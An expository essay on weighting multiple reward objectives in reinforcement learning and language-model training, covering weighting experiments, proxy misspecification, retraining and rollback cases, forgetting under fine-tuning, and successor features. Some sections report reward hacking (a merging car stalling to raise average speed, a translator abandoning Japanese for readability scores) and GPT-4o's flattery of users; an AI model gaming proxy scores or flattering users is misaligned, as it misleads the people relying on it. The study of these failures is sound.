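In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) tested weights on a different task. They trained two language models to turn written descriptions of business procedures into diagrams. Automated measures scored each diagram for following the rules of the notation, for readability and for faithfulness to the description. One reward weighted the three qualities equally, and three others each gave one quality three times the weight of either of the other two.

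With Llama 3.1 8B, every quality scored lower when emphasised than under equal weights. Tripling the relative weight on notation rules reduced the notation score from 0.93 to 0.66, and emphasising readability reduced readability from 0.93 to 0.81. With Qwen 2.5 14B, emphasising readability worked as intended, raising it from 0.92 to 0.95, but emphasising faithfulness lowered faithfulness slightly and raised readability to 0.96.

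Rombach and colleagues conclude that equal weights are the safest default, but their own control gives reason for caution. They trained with the equal-weight reward using two separately written programs that compute the same formula. When Llama started without prior training on diagrams, one run scored 0.84 on notation rules and the other 0.66. Single runs can evidently differ a lot, so the experiment is better evidence that the effects of weights are unpredictable than that emphasizing one objective is harmful.

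The best weight also depends on how much room for improvement an objective has. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026), a study of controlled text generation, reports results for rewriting sentences to change their sentiment. Turning positive sentences negative succeeded at least 99.4 per cent of the time under every weighting tried, and extra weight on fluency gave the best results. Turning negative sentences positive succeeded at most 40.2 per cent of the time, and extra weight on accuracy worked best for that task.

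The easiest objective to raise is not always obvious before training. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to call software tools, with separate rewards for making the right call and using the required format. Correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, when format was only starting to improve, even though format looks like the simpler skill. The correctness score ran from −3 to 3 and the format score from 0 to 1, so the wider range may explain why correctness levelled off first.

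### Weights that follow progress

Several methods from 2026 change the weights during training, so that an objective counts for less once the model has mostly achieved it. He et al. make each weight proportional to the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean. For a reward of 0 or 1, multiplying that ratio by the standard deviation gives 1 − p, the share of answers that fail. If every group looked like the group of 16, correctness would have a pull of 0.94 and length 0.5, whereas length has the stronger pull under equal weights.

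Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, normalise each reward separately, as GDPO does, and then shrink its weight as its average approaches the maximum:

adjusted weight = w(1 − s)^γ

Here s is the average score as a fraction of the possible range, and γ sets how strongly progress reduces the weight. At γ = 0, the method is the same as GDPO. At γ = 1, a reward that can only be 0 or 1 again has a pull of 1 − p, so the two approaches largely agree for such rewards.

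Wang and colleagues compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using a length reward that was zero for responses over 2,048 tokens. The average in the table covers four sets of math problems, including AIME.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | AIME accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8 | 50.0 | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2 | 8.3 | 834 |
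| GDPO | 42.6 | 22.2 | 487 |
| SAW (He and colleagues) | 47.4 | 25.6 | 855 |
| Wang and colleagues, γ = 0.75 | 49.9 | 28.3 | 856 |

Most methods left the model less accurate than before training. Even with the best one, the model lost almost half its accuracy on AIME, although its average rose slightly. Changing the weights during training reduced the harm from the easy objective but didn't remove it. He and colleagues also found small gains: on the larger of two models, their weighting raised tool-calling accuracy from 36.3 to 36.4 per cent with GRPO and from 35.6 to 36.6 per cent with GDPO.

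Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an objective's distance from its maximum score is not the same as how much it can still improve. If some problems are beyond the model, correctness keeps a large weight even when it can rise very little. The method also does not protect an objective once the model has achieved it. In 10 of 15 comparisons, more answers exceeded the length limit under this method than under GDPO.

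### When the score rises without the success

The length reward in these experiments measured what its designers wanted, since an answer under 4,000 tokens is short. The problem was that the model shortened its answers even when that made them less correct. A different failure occurs when an objective's score is a flawed proxy, which the system can raise without achieving what the score is meant to measure. For example, a delivery robot whose sensor detects only loud impacts could reduce its recorded breakages by crushing parcels quietly.

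In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled a system whose reward includes only some of the features of the world that a person values. All the features draw on shared resources, so lowering one always makes room to raise another. They proved that if the system keeps optimising and the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could still move resources from that feature to a rewarded one. Under further conditions, the person's overall welfare falls without limit.

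No choice of weights on the included features prevents this, because the omitted features have a weight of zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that the person can do better by updating the reward as the system runs, which makes later revision part of the solution. The theorem does not cover the length experiments, where the reward included correctness throughout.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested flawed proxies in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). In one simulation, an agent drove a car joining a motorway among simulated human drivers. The designers wanted short journey times but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged normally. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road, which kept the more numerous motorway cars moving fast but left the agent's car stuck. Across four environments, more capable agents often achieved higher proxy scores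 but worse real results, and their behaviour sometimes changed suddenly as capability grew.

Ichihara and colleagues found a newer case in machine translation. They trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability, which penalised difficult Japanese words. Under GRPO, Llama 3.2 3B learned to avoid those words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One English output scored 0.99 for readability. An independent language-model judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's 35.6 per cent of the time.

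Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores, so they had more influence on training, and the readability measure also accepted text that was not Japanese. When Ichihara and colleagues normalised each reward separately, the judge preferred the trained model 68.8 per cent of the time. Normalisation reduced the pressure to raise the readability score, but the measure still accepted text that was not Japanese. A score based on users' approval may have similarly contributed to the model's flattery of users after the 2025 GPT-4o update.

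Designers can tell the two failures apart with a measurement that the training did not use. If it confirms the rise in the score, the objective is merely easy to raise, and changing its weight may help. If it does not, they need to fix the score itself, because a new weight only changes how strongly training favors raising it.

### What conditions, thresholds and curves can do

A condition such as "reward short answers only if they are correct" sets a priority that a weighted sum can only approximate, but it withholds credit for partial success. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares adding rewards for format and correctness with multiplying them. Multiplying gives a reward only when the answer succeeds on both, so credit for each is conditional on the other.

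The results depended on the model. Multiplying the rewards for correctness and format raised the overall score of DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on science questions from 41.4 to 44.4, but lowered that of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 63.2 to 54.3. On the harder set of questions, Qwen used the required format 77 per cent of the time after training on the sum of the rewards. After training on the product, it did so 38 per cent of the time, almost the same as before training. A product gives little reward for using the format when the answer is wrong, so a model that is usually wrong learns little about the format from it.

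Fang and colleagues also gave correctness priority. They compared lengths only among correct answers and removed the part of the length gradient that opposed correctness. Their model became 1.1 percentage points more accurate than the starting model and used 19 per cent fewer tokens. GRPO and GDPO produced even shorter answers but lost about five or six points of accuracy. Because Fang and colleagues changed both how they compared lengths and how they handled gradients, the result does not show how much comparing only correct answers contributed alone.

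A threshold gives credit for an objective up to a target and none beyond it. This stops the system from sacrificing other objectives for further gains on one that is already good enough. But in experiments with agents meant to limit side effects, Vamplew and colleagues found that a strict safety threshold sometimes made an agent stop doing useful work during training, because every action that would finish the task seemed too risky.

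A smoother alternative is to apply a concave transform to each score before adding them up. The curve flattens as a score rises, so each further gain counts for less, and a bad score counts heavily. The sum therefore favours improving whichever objective is doing worst, an approach researchers call soft maximin. Saturation-aware weighting resembles training on an average of transformed scores, because its adjusted weight (1 − s)^γ is the slope of a concave curve.

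A transform has no useful effect on a single reward that is always 0 or 1, because only the gap between the two values matters. To be useful, it has to act on a graded score or on an average over many attempts. The units also matter. Suppose the delivery robot's operator applies the curve 1 − e^(−x) to parcels and to negative breakages, and adds the results. If x counts single items, route C is best, because the curve heavily penalizes six or even two breakages. If x counts items in twenties, B is best, at 0.190 against 0.181 for C. The choice of units therefore acts as a hidden weight, whereas changing both units together in a weighted sum would leave the ranking unchanged.

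### Consequences for revision

All of these experiments trained separate copies from a common starting point. None changed a weight partway through a run and measured the response. They still give an operator reason to doubt that a new weight will change behaviour proportionately, and the doubt is greatest for an objective the system has already maximised.

Suppose an operator wants longer answers from the model that GDPO trained at equal weights. On AIME, only 0.2 per cent of its answers exceeded the length limit. At that rate, a group of 16 would contain a long answer about 3 per cent of the time. In every other group, all the answers get the same length reward, so the weight on that reward makes no difference. Even deleting the length reward would not directly encourage longer answers. The correctness reward could, but only when a long answer appeared and scored better. The model is in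 the same position as the robot that never retried route A after the penalty fell.

Besides changing the rewards, the operator may have to change what the model tries, for example by adding long worked solutions to its training. Before relying on a weight, the operator could do a few short training runs at different values to see whether it has any effect.

A stated weight is even harder to interpret when weights adjust automatically. With γ at 1, an objective at 95 per cent of its maximum keeps 5 per cent of its stated weight, while one at 40 per cent keeps 60 per cent. If the two had equal stated weights and the operator doubled the first objective's, its adjusted weight would still be only a sixth of the other's.

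## What it takes to change the weights after training

Even if short test runs show that a new weight would have the intended effect, the trained system still has the old trade-off. Developers can use the new weights to train a system from scratch or to continue training the existing one. They can also put an earlier version back into service. If the system follows written instructions, as language models do, developers can tell it to behave differently without further training.

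| Response | Main cost | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | A full training run | The training data, with any faults in it |
| Continue training | Part of a run, and possibly a weaker final system | The old network, including habits that the new training does not reach |
| Return to an earlier version | All improvements since that version | The earlier version's trade-off |
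| Add instructions | Very little, apart from testing | Everything the system learned |

The delivery robot takes no instructions, so its operator has to choose among the other three.

### Continuing or restarting

Developers rarely publish what these choices require. One exception is *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), which describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. Its single training run lasted from June 2018 to April 2019, and near the end of it the system beat the world champions.

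OpenAI Five learned from a weighted sum of 21 signals. Winning was worth 5, the death of a hero (the character each player controls) cost 1, and each unit of gold earned 0.006. The team chose these numbers at the start from its knowledge of the game and afterwards made only minor adjustments, so the project was not a clean test of changing weights. But one weight did change a great deal. "Team spirit", written τ, set how far the five heroes shared their rewards:

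hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

If one hero earns 5 and the others earn nothing, a τ of 0.3 gives that hero 3.8 and each of the others 0.3. At a τ of 1, all five get 1. The developers wanted to end at 1 but started at 0.3, because individual rewards gave a clearer signal while the heroes were learning basic skills. The same network learned under both settings, with a gradual transition between them.

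Most of the other changes were to the game's rules, the information the system received and the actions it could take. The team made more than twenty such changes without restarting training, about one every two weeks, and called the method surgery. When they added an input, they set the weights on its new connections to zero. The enlarged network then behaved exactly as before, and further training could strengthen those connections if the input proved useful.

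They also phased in new features, slowly raising the share of practice games that included them from none to all. When they skipped this step for one action that a script had previously controlled, the system used the action badly at first. It then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everybody misused that action, and its skill dropped significantly. A sudden large change in objective weights could plausibly cause similar damage, which is a reason to phase in such changes too.

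Between May and July 2019, the team spent two months training a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final code and game version. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with about 770 for OpenAI Five by the time of the championship match. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. Rerun won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped it. Berner and colleagues concluded that OpenAI Five, which they had repeatedly altered during training, had levelled off at a lower skill than a system trained from scratch could reach.

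Rerun took a fifth as much compute as the whole history of OpenAI Five, but an operator who wants to make one change has to compare a restart with continuing from the existing weights. A restart took two months, and changes came every week or two. By the team's rough estimate, restarting after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten, although in practice they would have made fewer changes. They moved to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match, which left no time for a restart. Rerun needed so little compute partly because the team had already learned good settings from the long run.

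Continued training left remnants of an early experiment in the network. The team had varied team spirit at random from game to game and given the system the current value through a set of 128 learned numbers. They soon gave up the experiment, but surgery could not easily remove parts of a network, so the 128 numbers remained as a constant input. Much later, a team member found that replacing them with zeros produced a system that won about 55 per cent of games against the unaltered one. Berner and colleagues suggest that training had not found this improvement because it increased wins without raising the weighted reward.

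Restarting also led to a problem in Rerun, where the system went into decline when the game included Divine Rapier, an item that falls to the ground when its owner dies. The decline did not occur when the team banned the item. The original run had included the item only after team spirit reached 1. The team hypothesizes that with less sharing, individual rewards became too erratic to predict when a valuable item changed hands. If so, the effect of a weight can depend on what else the system is learning at the time, and a fresh run with the final settings will not always go as smoothly as the original.

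### Starting from a stored policy

Continued training usually starts from the latest policy, but an older one may suit the new weights better. In *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005) proposed storing a small number of policies, then choosing one to improve whenever the weights change. They reasoned that a few policies may cover the infinitely many possible weightings well. They tested the method on network routing and on a version of Buridan's ass, the puzzle of an animal between two piles of food. According to Abels and colleagues' summary, continuing from a stored policy was much better than restarting at every change.

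The method stores each policy with its average result on each objective. When the weights change, it multiplies each stored result by the new weight for that objective and picks the policy with the highest total. Suppose the delivery robot has trained with weights on breakage of 0.5 and 1.75, so the operator has stored one policy that takes route A and another that takes route C. If the weight is now 1.25, A scores 2.5 and C scores 4, so training starts from the route C policy.

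That choice gives the best service in the meantime, but it is not necessarily the shortest way to the best policy. A robot that starts from route B, worth 4.5, only has to change its move at the second junction to reach A, whereas one that starts from C must also change its first move. An operator who recorded only total rewards would also have to run each stored policy on some trial trips at the new price, which still takes much less work than training.

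Natarajan and Tadepalli worked on problems small enough for the agent to store a value for every situation. A deep network that has already been trained may have useful skills but may also have lost some plasticity, so their result does not guarantee that a warm start will work better than training from scratch for such a network.

### Rollbacks and instructions

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the causes and the repair. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

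Adding an objective can reduce the relative weight of existing objectives even if nobody changes their weights directly. If a reward consists of one signal with a weight of 1 and developers add another with a weight of 0.5, the original signal's share of the total weight falls from 100 to 67 per cent. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, and the update also changed how memory was handled and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have contributed in combination. The case therefore does not show how much effect the new signal had by itself.

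The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. The company says this quickly mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI stopped the harm without retraining by rolling back the GPT-4o update, but this also removed whatever was good in it. A corrected model would need another update, and each of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o involved new training after pretraining. The rollback was practical because the company noticed the fault within days. Before release, automated tests had generally looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new model. Only some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

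OpenAI had fewer options for fixing a fault that it found late. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, the reward for this personality was higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, mentions of creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate in responses without the personality, and a later model learned from examples that included answers containing creatures.

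OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than its predecessor, although it never launched with that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its programming tool. It also published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the goblins back, so the habit evidently remains in the model.

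Reverting to an older version would have been a poor remedy, since the habit went back at least to GPT-5.1. A newly trained model would also have learned the habit from any old answers left in its training data. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that filtering out examples with undesirable properties often works surprisingly poorly.

### How far later training moves a model

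After pretraining, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach a language model to imitate example answers. They then apply preference training, which makes the model more likely to give answers that people or other models prefer. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, investigated which stage sets the values a model expresses. They used Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion.

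At regular points in training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the issue. Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance over a training stage. Drift time is the share of the stage's steps before that average comes close to its highest or lowest level.

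Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' answers early in training, sometimes by a large amount. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and this probability came close to its peak within 9 per cent of the steps. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. These changes reflected the training data. Among the relevant examples that Bhatia and colleagues sampled, 72.3 per cent in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent in Alpaca were supportive, although both datasets are mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions.

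Preference training on standard data generally had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in such data usually take a similar stance and differ mostly in style. They therefore built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supports a position and one that opposes it. They compared PPO, which trains a separate model to predict preferences and uses its scores as rewards, with DPO and SimPO, which learn directly from the pairs of answers. The table shows the change in the probability of support for immigration.

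| Algorithm | Standard preference data | Contrasting data, supportive answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| SimPO | 0.18 | 0.15 |

On this topic, the contrasting data made a large difference only with DPO. When the experimenters reversed the labels so that opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, which did not become its dominant stance. Standard data sometimes had a sizable effect too. With SimPO, it raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, more than SFT on Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

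Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Reducing the penalty allowed larger shifts. In effect, staying close to the SFT model is another objective with its own weight. An operator who changes the other weights but keeps a strong penalty may therefore see little change in behaviour.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* suggests that SFT also matters most in much larger models. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models, which had gone through further stages such as reinforcement learning. The SFT-only models were very similar to the released ones in how often they gave unsafe answers, refused harmless requests or cheated on a programming task. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families or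 future versions of Gemini.

These results are compatible with the goblins, which came from a reward signal that consistently favoured one kind of answer over another, whereas standard preference data contains little contrast in values. The Gemini comparison shows that the later stages, as Google DeepMind ran them, changed little on those tests. It doesn't show what differently weighted rewards would have done. Bhatia and colleagues changed the data and algorithms and measured opinions. Neither study changed the weights on a set of objectives.

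### Whether new training replaces the old

If developers continue training a system until it behaves as they want, the old behaviour may be gone from the network or only suppressed. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that suppression comes first and loss much later. They pretrained small language models on an artificial language with known grammatical rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of those rules. The models soon almost stopped using the dropped rules when producing text, but could still interpret text that used them. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

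Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to two kinds of movement in the network's parameters. The new data push some parameters steadily in one direction, so after t steps at learning rate η they have moved a distance proportional to ηt. Random variation between batches pushes parameters back and forth, so the net movement grows only as η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for steady movement and 1/η² for random movement.

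If the learning rate is cut to a third, suppressing the old behaviour should take three times as many steps, and losing the underlying knowledge should take nine times as many. Experiments at three learning rates matched this prediction. Luo and colleagues could also preserve the knowledge by pulling the parameters towards their original values during training.

They repeated the test with a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after that step. If they reintroduced French before step 100, the model recovered it immediately, but after that its ability to relearn French dropped significantly. In larger code-writing models, they found a similar gap only in limited cases.

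Several other studies found abilities or behaviours that survived under later training:

- In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), models that had practised on repeated solutions lost mathematical ability in a later training stage and ended well below the model they started from. Brief training on chat answers with no mathematical content brought the ability back.
- *Why Does Off-Model SFT Degrade Capabilities?* describes a model that trained on examples with two different labels in its instructions. It lost ability under one label and kept it under the other, so the damage was a habit tied to context.
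- In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited the parameters of five models to stop them refusing requests or to make their answers shorter. Later fine-tuning could restore the original behaviour while leaving the edit in place.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a general theory of why fine-tuning is fragile. They found that models tend to revert to their pretraining behaviour when fine-tuned further, and that larger models and those with more pretraining data revert more strongly. According to their theorem, when a small amount of new data disturbs a model, its fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning data, the model's fit to the fine-tuning data worsens roughly a thousand times as fast as its fit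 to the pretraining data.

The proof treats the model as if it had learned from all the data at once, so it does not capture the order of training. The theory has some experimental support. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises work by Ji and colleagues, who found that models with more alignment training did better at first but deteriorated faster when trained on opposing examples. If an operator has replaced one set of weights with another, the theory predicts a drift towards pretrained behaviour. It gives no particular reason to expect the old weighting to return, because both weightings came from small training stages after pretraining.

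Developers can also make the effects of earlier training last longer. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments on models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. Models that performed identically after one round of fine-tuning could differ substantially in how much of that performance they kept after the next. They kept more when some of the data from the first round had also been mixed into pretraining. The same technique would presumably make a mistaken trade-off more durable too.

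Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, and Luo and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for future work. The evidence still suggests two precautions. After a short round of training with new weights, the operator should test for the old behaviour again whenever the model receives another update, even an unrelated one. Before a long round, the operator should keep a copy of the old system, because it may be impossible to recover that system's abilities through further training.

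### When a new weight requires retraining

The common warning that changing the weights "may require retraining" can mean either further training or training again from scratch. Sometimes neither is necessary. A small change in a weight may not change the best behaviour. If a stored version already makes the right trade-off, the operator can restore it, as OpenAI did in about a day for a service with a very large number of users. An instruction may be enough if the model follows it reliably and occasional lapses do little harm. A weight-conditioned policy needs no retraining for weights within the range it trained on.

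Further training is necessary when the best behaviour has changed, the system learned only from the old weighted total, and neither a stored version nor an instruction produces the new behaviour. Many robots and industrial controllers meet these conditions. The operator can usually start from the existing network, and the experience of OpenAI Five suggests that this is the practical choice when changes are frequent or a deadline is near. Retraining from scratch is more attractive when the objectives and environment have settled, when final performance matters more than the delay, or when the old network no longer learns well.

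In other cases the warning is too mild, because retraining with a new weight may not be enough. Training examples written by an earlier model can preserve the old trade-off, and a strong penalty for diverging from the old model can cancel most of the effect of a new weight. The operator then has to change the data or the penalty as well.

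## Learning a separate value for each objective

The delivery robot had to make new trips after each change of price because it stored only totals. A robot that stores a component value for each objective can calculate new totals without making more trips. Those totals are exact for the robot's old behaviour, but a different behaviour may be better under the new weight.

### Re-scoring a fixed policy

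Let Q_i^π(s, a) be the component value for objective i under policy π. When the reward is a weighted sum, the value of the total splits up in the same way:

Q^π(s, a) = E^π[Σ_t γ^t Σ_i w_i r_i,t] = Σ_i w_i E^π[Σ_t γ^t r_i,t] = Σ_i w_i Q_i^π(s, a)

Here E^π is the average over everything that can happen when the agent follows π, and r_i,t is the reward for objective i after t further steps. The second step only changes the order of addition, so the result holds for any weights. But π is the same policy throughout, so new weights give the correct new score for that policy but do not identify the best policy under those weights.

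The robot trained with a breakage weight of 0.5 stores (10, −6) for Left, because it then takes A, and (4, 0) for Right. At a weight of 1.25, it makes the same mistake as the robot with a successor representation. It goes right for a score of 4, because its old route now scores only 2.5, but Left followed by B would score 4.5. If the operator carried the robot to the second junction, it would choose correctly, because it has separate vectors for A and B there.

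The same stored values work well at most other prices.

| Price of a breakage | Best route | Route the robot takes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | A | A |
| 0.75 to 1 | B | B |
| 1 to 1.5 | B | C |
| Above 1.5 | C | C |

The robot could correct the error by updating the value of Left once more, with B as the next move. A stored record of an earlier trip would be enough. On a route with many decisions, the robot would need many such updates, which would amount to further training.

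The component values must also all describe the same policy. If a designer trained the parcel value as if the robot always maximised parcels, and the breakage value as if it always avoided breakages, Left would get the vector (10, −2), which combines the parcels of route A with the breakages of route B. With a weight of 1.75 on breakages, Left would score 6.5 and the robot would prefer it to Right, although no route beyond Left scores more than 3.5. To prevent this, the learning rule has to choose the next action by the weighted total and use that same action to update every component.

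In the mining-cart experiments of Abels and colleagues, the baseline network learned a value for each objective but still did worse whenever the prices jumped. The limit to a fixed policy may help explain this result.

Component values are also averages, which are enough to compute a weighted sum but not to apply every rule. A route that breaks nothing on nine trips and 20 items on the tenth averages two breakages per trip, the same as route B. An operator who wants no more than three breakages on any single trip could not use the stored values to tell the two routes apart.

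### Combining several policies

An agent can store component values for more than one policy. With policies from training at prices of 0.5 and 1.75, Natarajan and Tadepalli's method would send the delivery robot to C at a price of 1.25, because it picks a single stored policy whenever the weights change. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing again at every decision instead. For each possible move, the agent re-scores all its stored policies with the new weights and keeps the highest score. It then takes the move whose highest score is best:

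π(s) = argmax_a max_i Q^{π_i}(s, a)

They call this generalised policy improvement. It does better than picking a whole policy because a policy also specifies what to do in places it normally avoids. The policy from training at 1.75 goes right at the first junction. But at the second junction it would take B, which is worth 3.5 at that price, while A is worth −0.5. If the robot tried Left often enough during that training to learn accurate values, it has stored (7, −2) for Left under this policy. At the new price of 1.25, the scores at the first junction are:

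| Stored policy | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Trained at 1.75 | 4.5 | 4 |

The robot goes left, takes B and earns 4.5, although neither stored policy would have followed that route from the start. With these two policies, it finds the best route at every price. In this small example, the second policy's values alone would be enough. On longer routes, the highest score can come from different policies at different points.

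Barreto and colleagues proved a guarantee for the method. If every stored estimate is within ε of the true value, then

Q^π(s, a) ≥ max_i Q^{π_i}(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

With exact estimates, the combined policy is at least as good as the best stored policy from every state. But if the estimates are off by up to ε, its return can fall short by as much as 200ε at a discount rate of 0.99, so errors of 0.01 could lower the return by 2 units in the worst case.

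As Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, point out, being no worse than a weak set of policies is not much of an assurance. A second theorem from Barreto and colleagues is more useful here, because it compares the result with the best possible policy for the new weights. The shortfall is at most

(2/(1 − γ)) × (φ_max × d + ε)

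where d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights the agent trained on, and φ_max is the largest size of the reward vector in a single step. An operator who expects revisions within a certain range can therefore spread the training weights over that range, so that no likely revision is far from one of them.

Alver and Precup proved that one policy per objective is enough to cover every possible weighting, provided that the environment contains no randomness and the agent can pursue each objective fully without affecting the others. They train each policy with a positive weight on its own objective and negative weights on the rest. The result concerns total reward without discounting, so it does not distinguish fast solutions from slow ones. The delivery robot can't pursue its objectives independently, because the route that delivers the most parcels also breaks the most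 items. Many practical trade-offs have this form, so a designer can't rely on one policy per objective in those cases.

### What the adaptation experiments measured

Barreto and colleagues call their stored vectors successor features. A feature is any quantity that the agent can measure at each step, and a successor feature is the expected discounted sum of that quantity under a given policy. If each feature is the reward for one objective, the successor features are the policy's component values. An agent can also track features that nobody currently rewards, in case someone rewards them later. The successor representation is essentially the special case with one feature per state.

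In their first experiment, an agent moved through four rooms and picked up three kinds of object on the way to a goal. The reward for each kind was a random number between −1 and 1, and the experimenters changed all three rewards every 20,000 steps to create 250 successive tasks. The agent earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method that reuses whole policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. These figures do not measure the effect of re-weighting alone, because the agent kept learning during each task and stored a new policy each time. It also had to work out the new weights from the rewards it received, whereas an operator who revises weights can supply them directly.

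A second experiment used a simulated arm with 12 target positions. The agent trained on only four of them, but its performance on the other eight also improved. The designers had made the distance to each of the 12 targets a feature, so the agent learned predictions about the other eight during training. The experiment therefore resembles a change of weights more than the addition of a new objective.

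Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) report a clear test of this approach in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*. Their agent moved around a 10 by 10 grid and collected two kinds of object, called coffee and food. It learned one policy for seeking coffee and another for food. The researchers then changed the weights without training it further. When coffee had a positive weight and food a negative one, the agent immediately collected coffee and mostly avoided food, although it had never been trained to avoid anything. A Q-learning agent trained from scratch on this task began far behind but eventually overtook it.

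The researchers also illustrate a limit of the method with a commuter who knows several routes to the office. If the commuter wants both good coffee and good food, the best route goes through café A and then café B. The method finds this route only if a stored policy already connects the two cafés.

Generalised policy improvement has also been used to model how people handle new tasks. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* compares a planner, which evaluates every possible strategy on the new task, with an agent that re-scores only the strategies that were best in earlier tasks. The two models predict different choices when the best strategy for the new task was not the best in any earlier task.

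### Hunger, thirst and salt

Animals change their own weights all the time, since food matters more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and multiplies it by the current need when choosing:

V(x) = Σ_i m_i V_i(x)

V_i(x) is the expected future amount of reward type i from situation x, and m_i is how much the animal currently needs it.

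Millidge and colleagues compare this with an earlier model that also keeps separate values but multiplies each reward by the need before learning from it. The two models behave identically as long as needs stay constant. When a need changes, the earlier model's values still reflect the old need, and it has to experience the reward again to correct them. Separate values therefore allow immediate adaptation only if the model learns from unweighted rewards. An engineer who had trained an artificial agent on weighted rewards could recover each unweighted value by dividing by the old weight, provided that weight was known and was not zero.

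Robinson and Berridge (2013) give striking evidence that animals can do this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They taught rats that when one metal lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water three times as salty as seawater in the mouth. Another lever meant sugar water, and a third meant nothing. The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever and to approach and nibble the sugar lever. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency, which the rats had never experienced.

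The next day the experimenters presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed it and nibbled it, although the salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Once the rats' salt levels were back to normal, their attraction to the salt lever partly turned back into avoidance, again without another taste of the solution.

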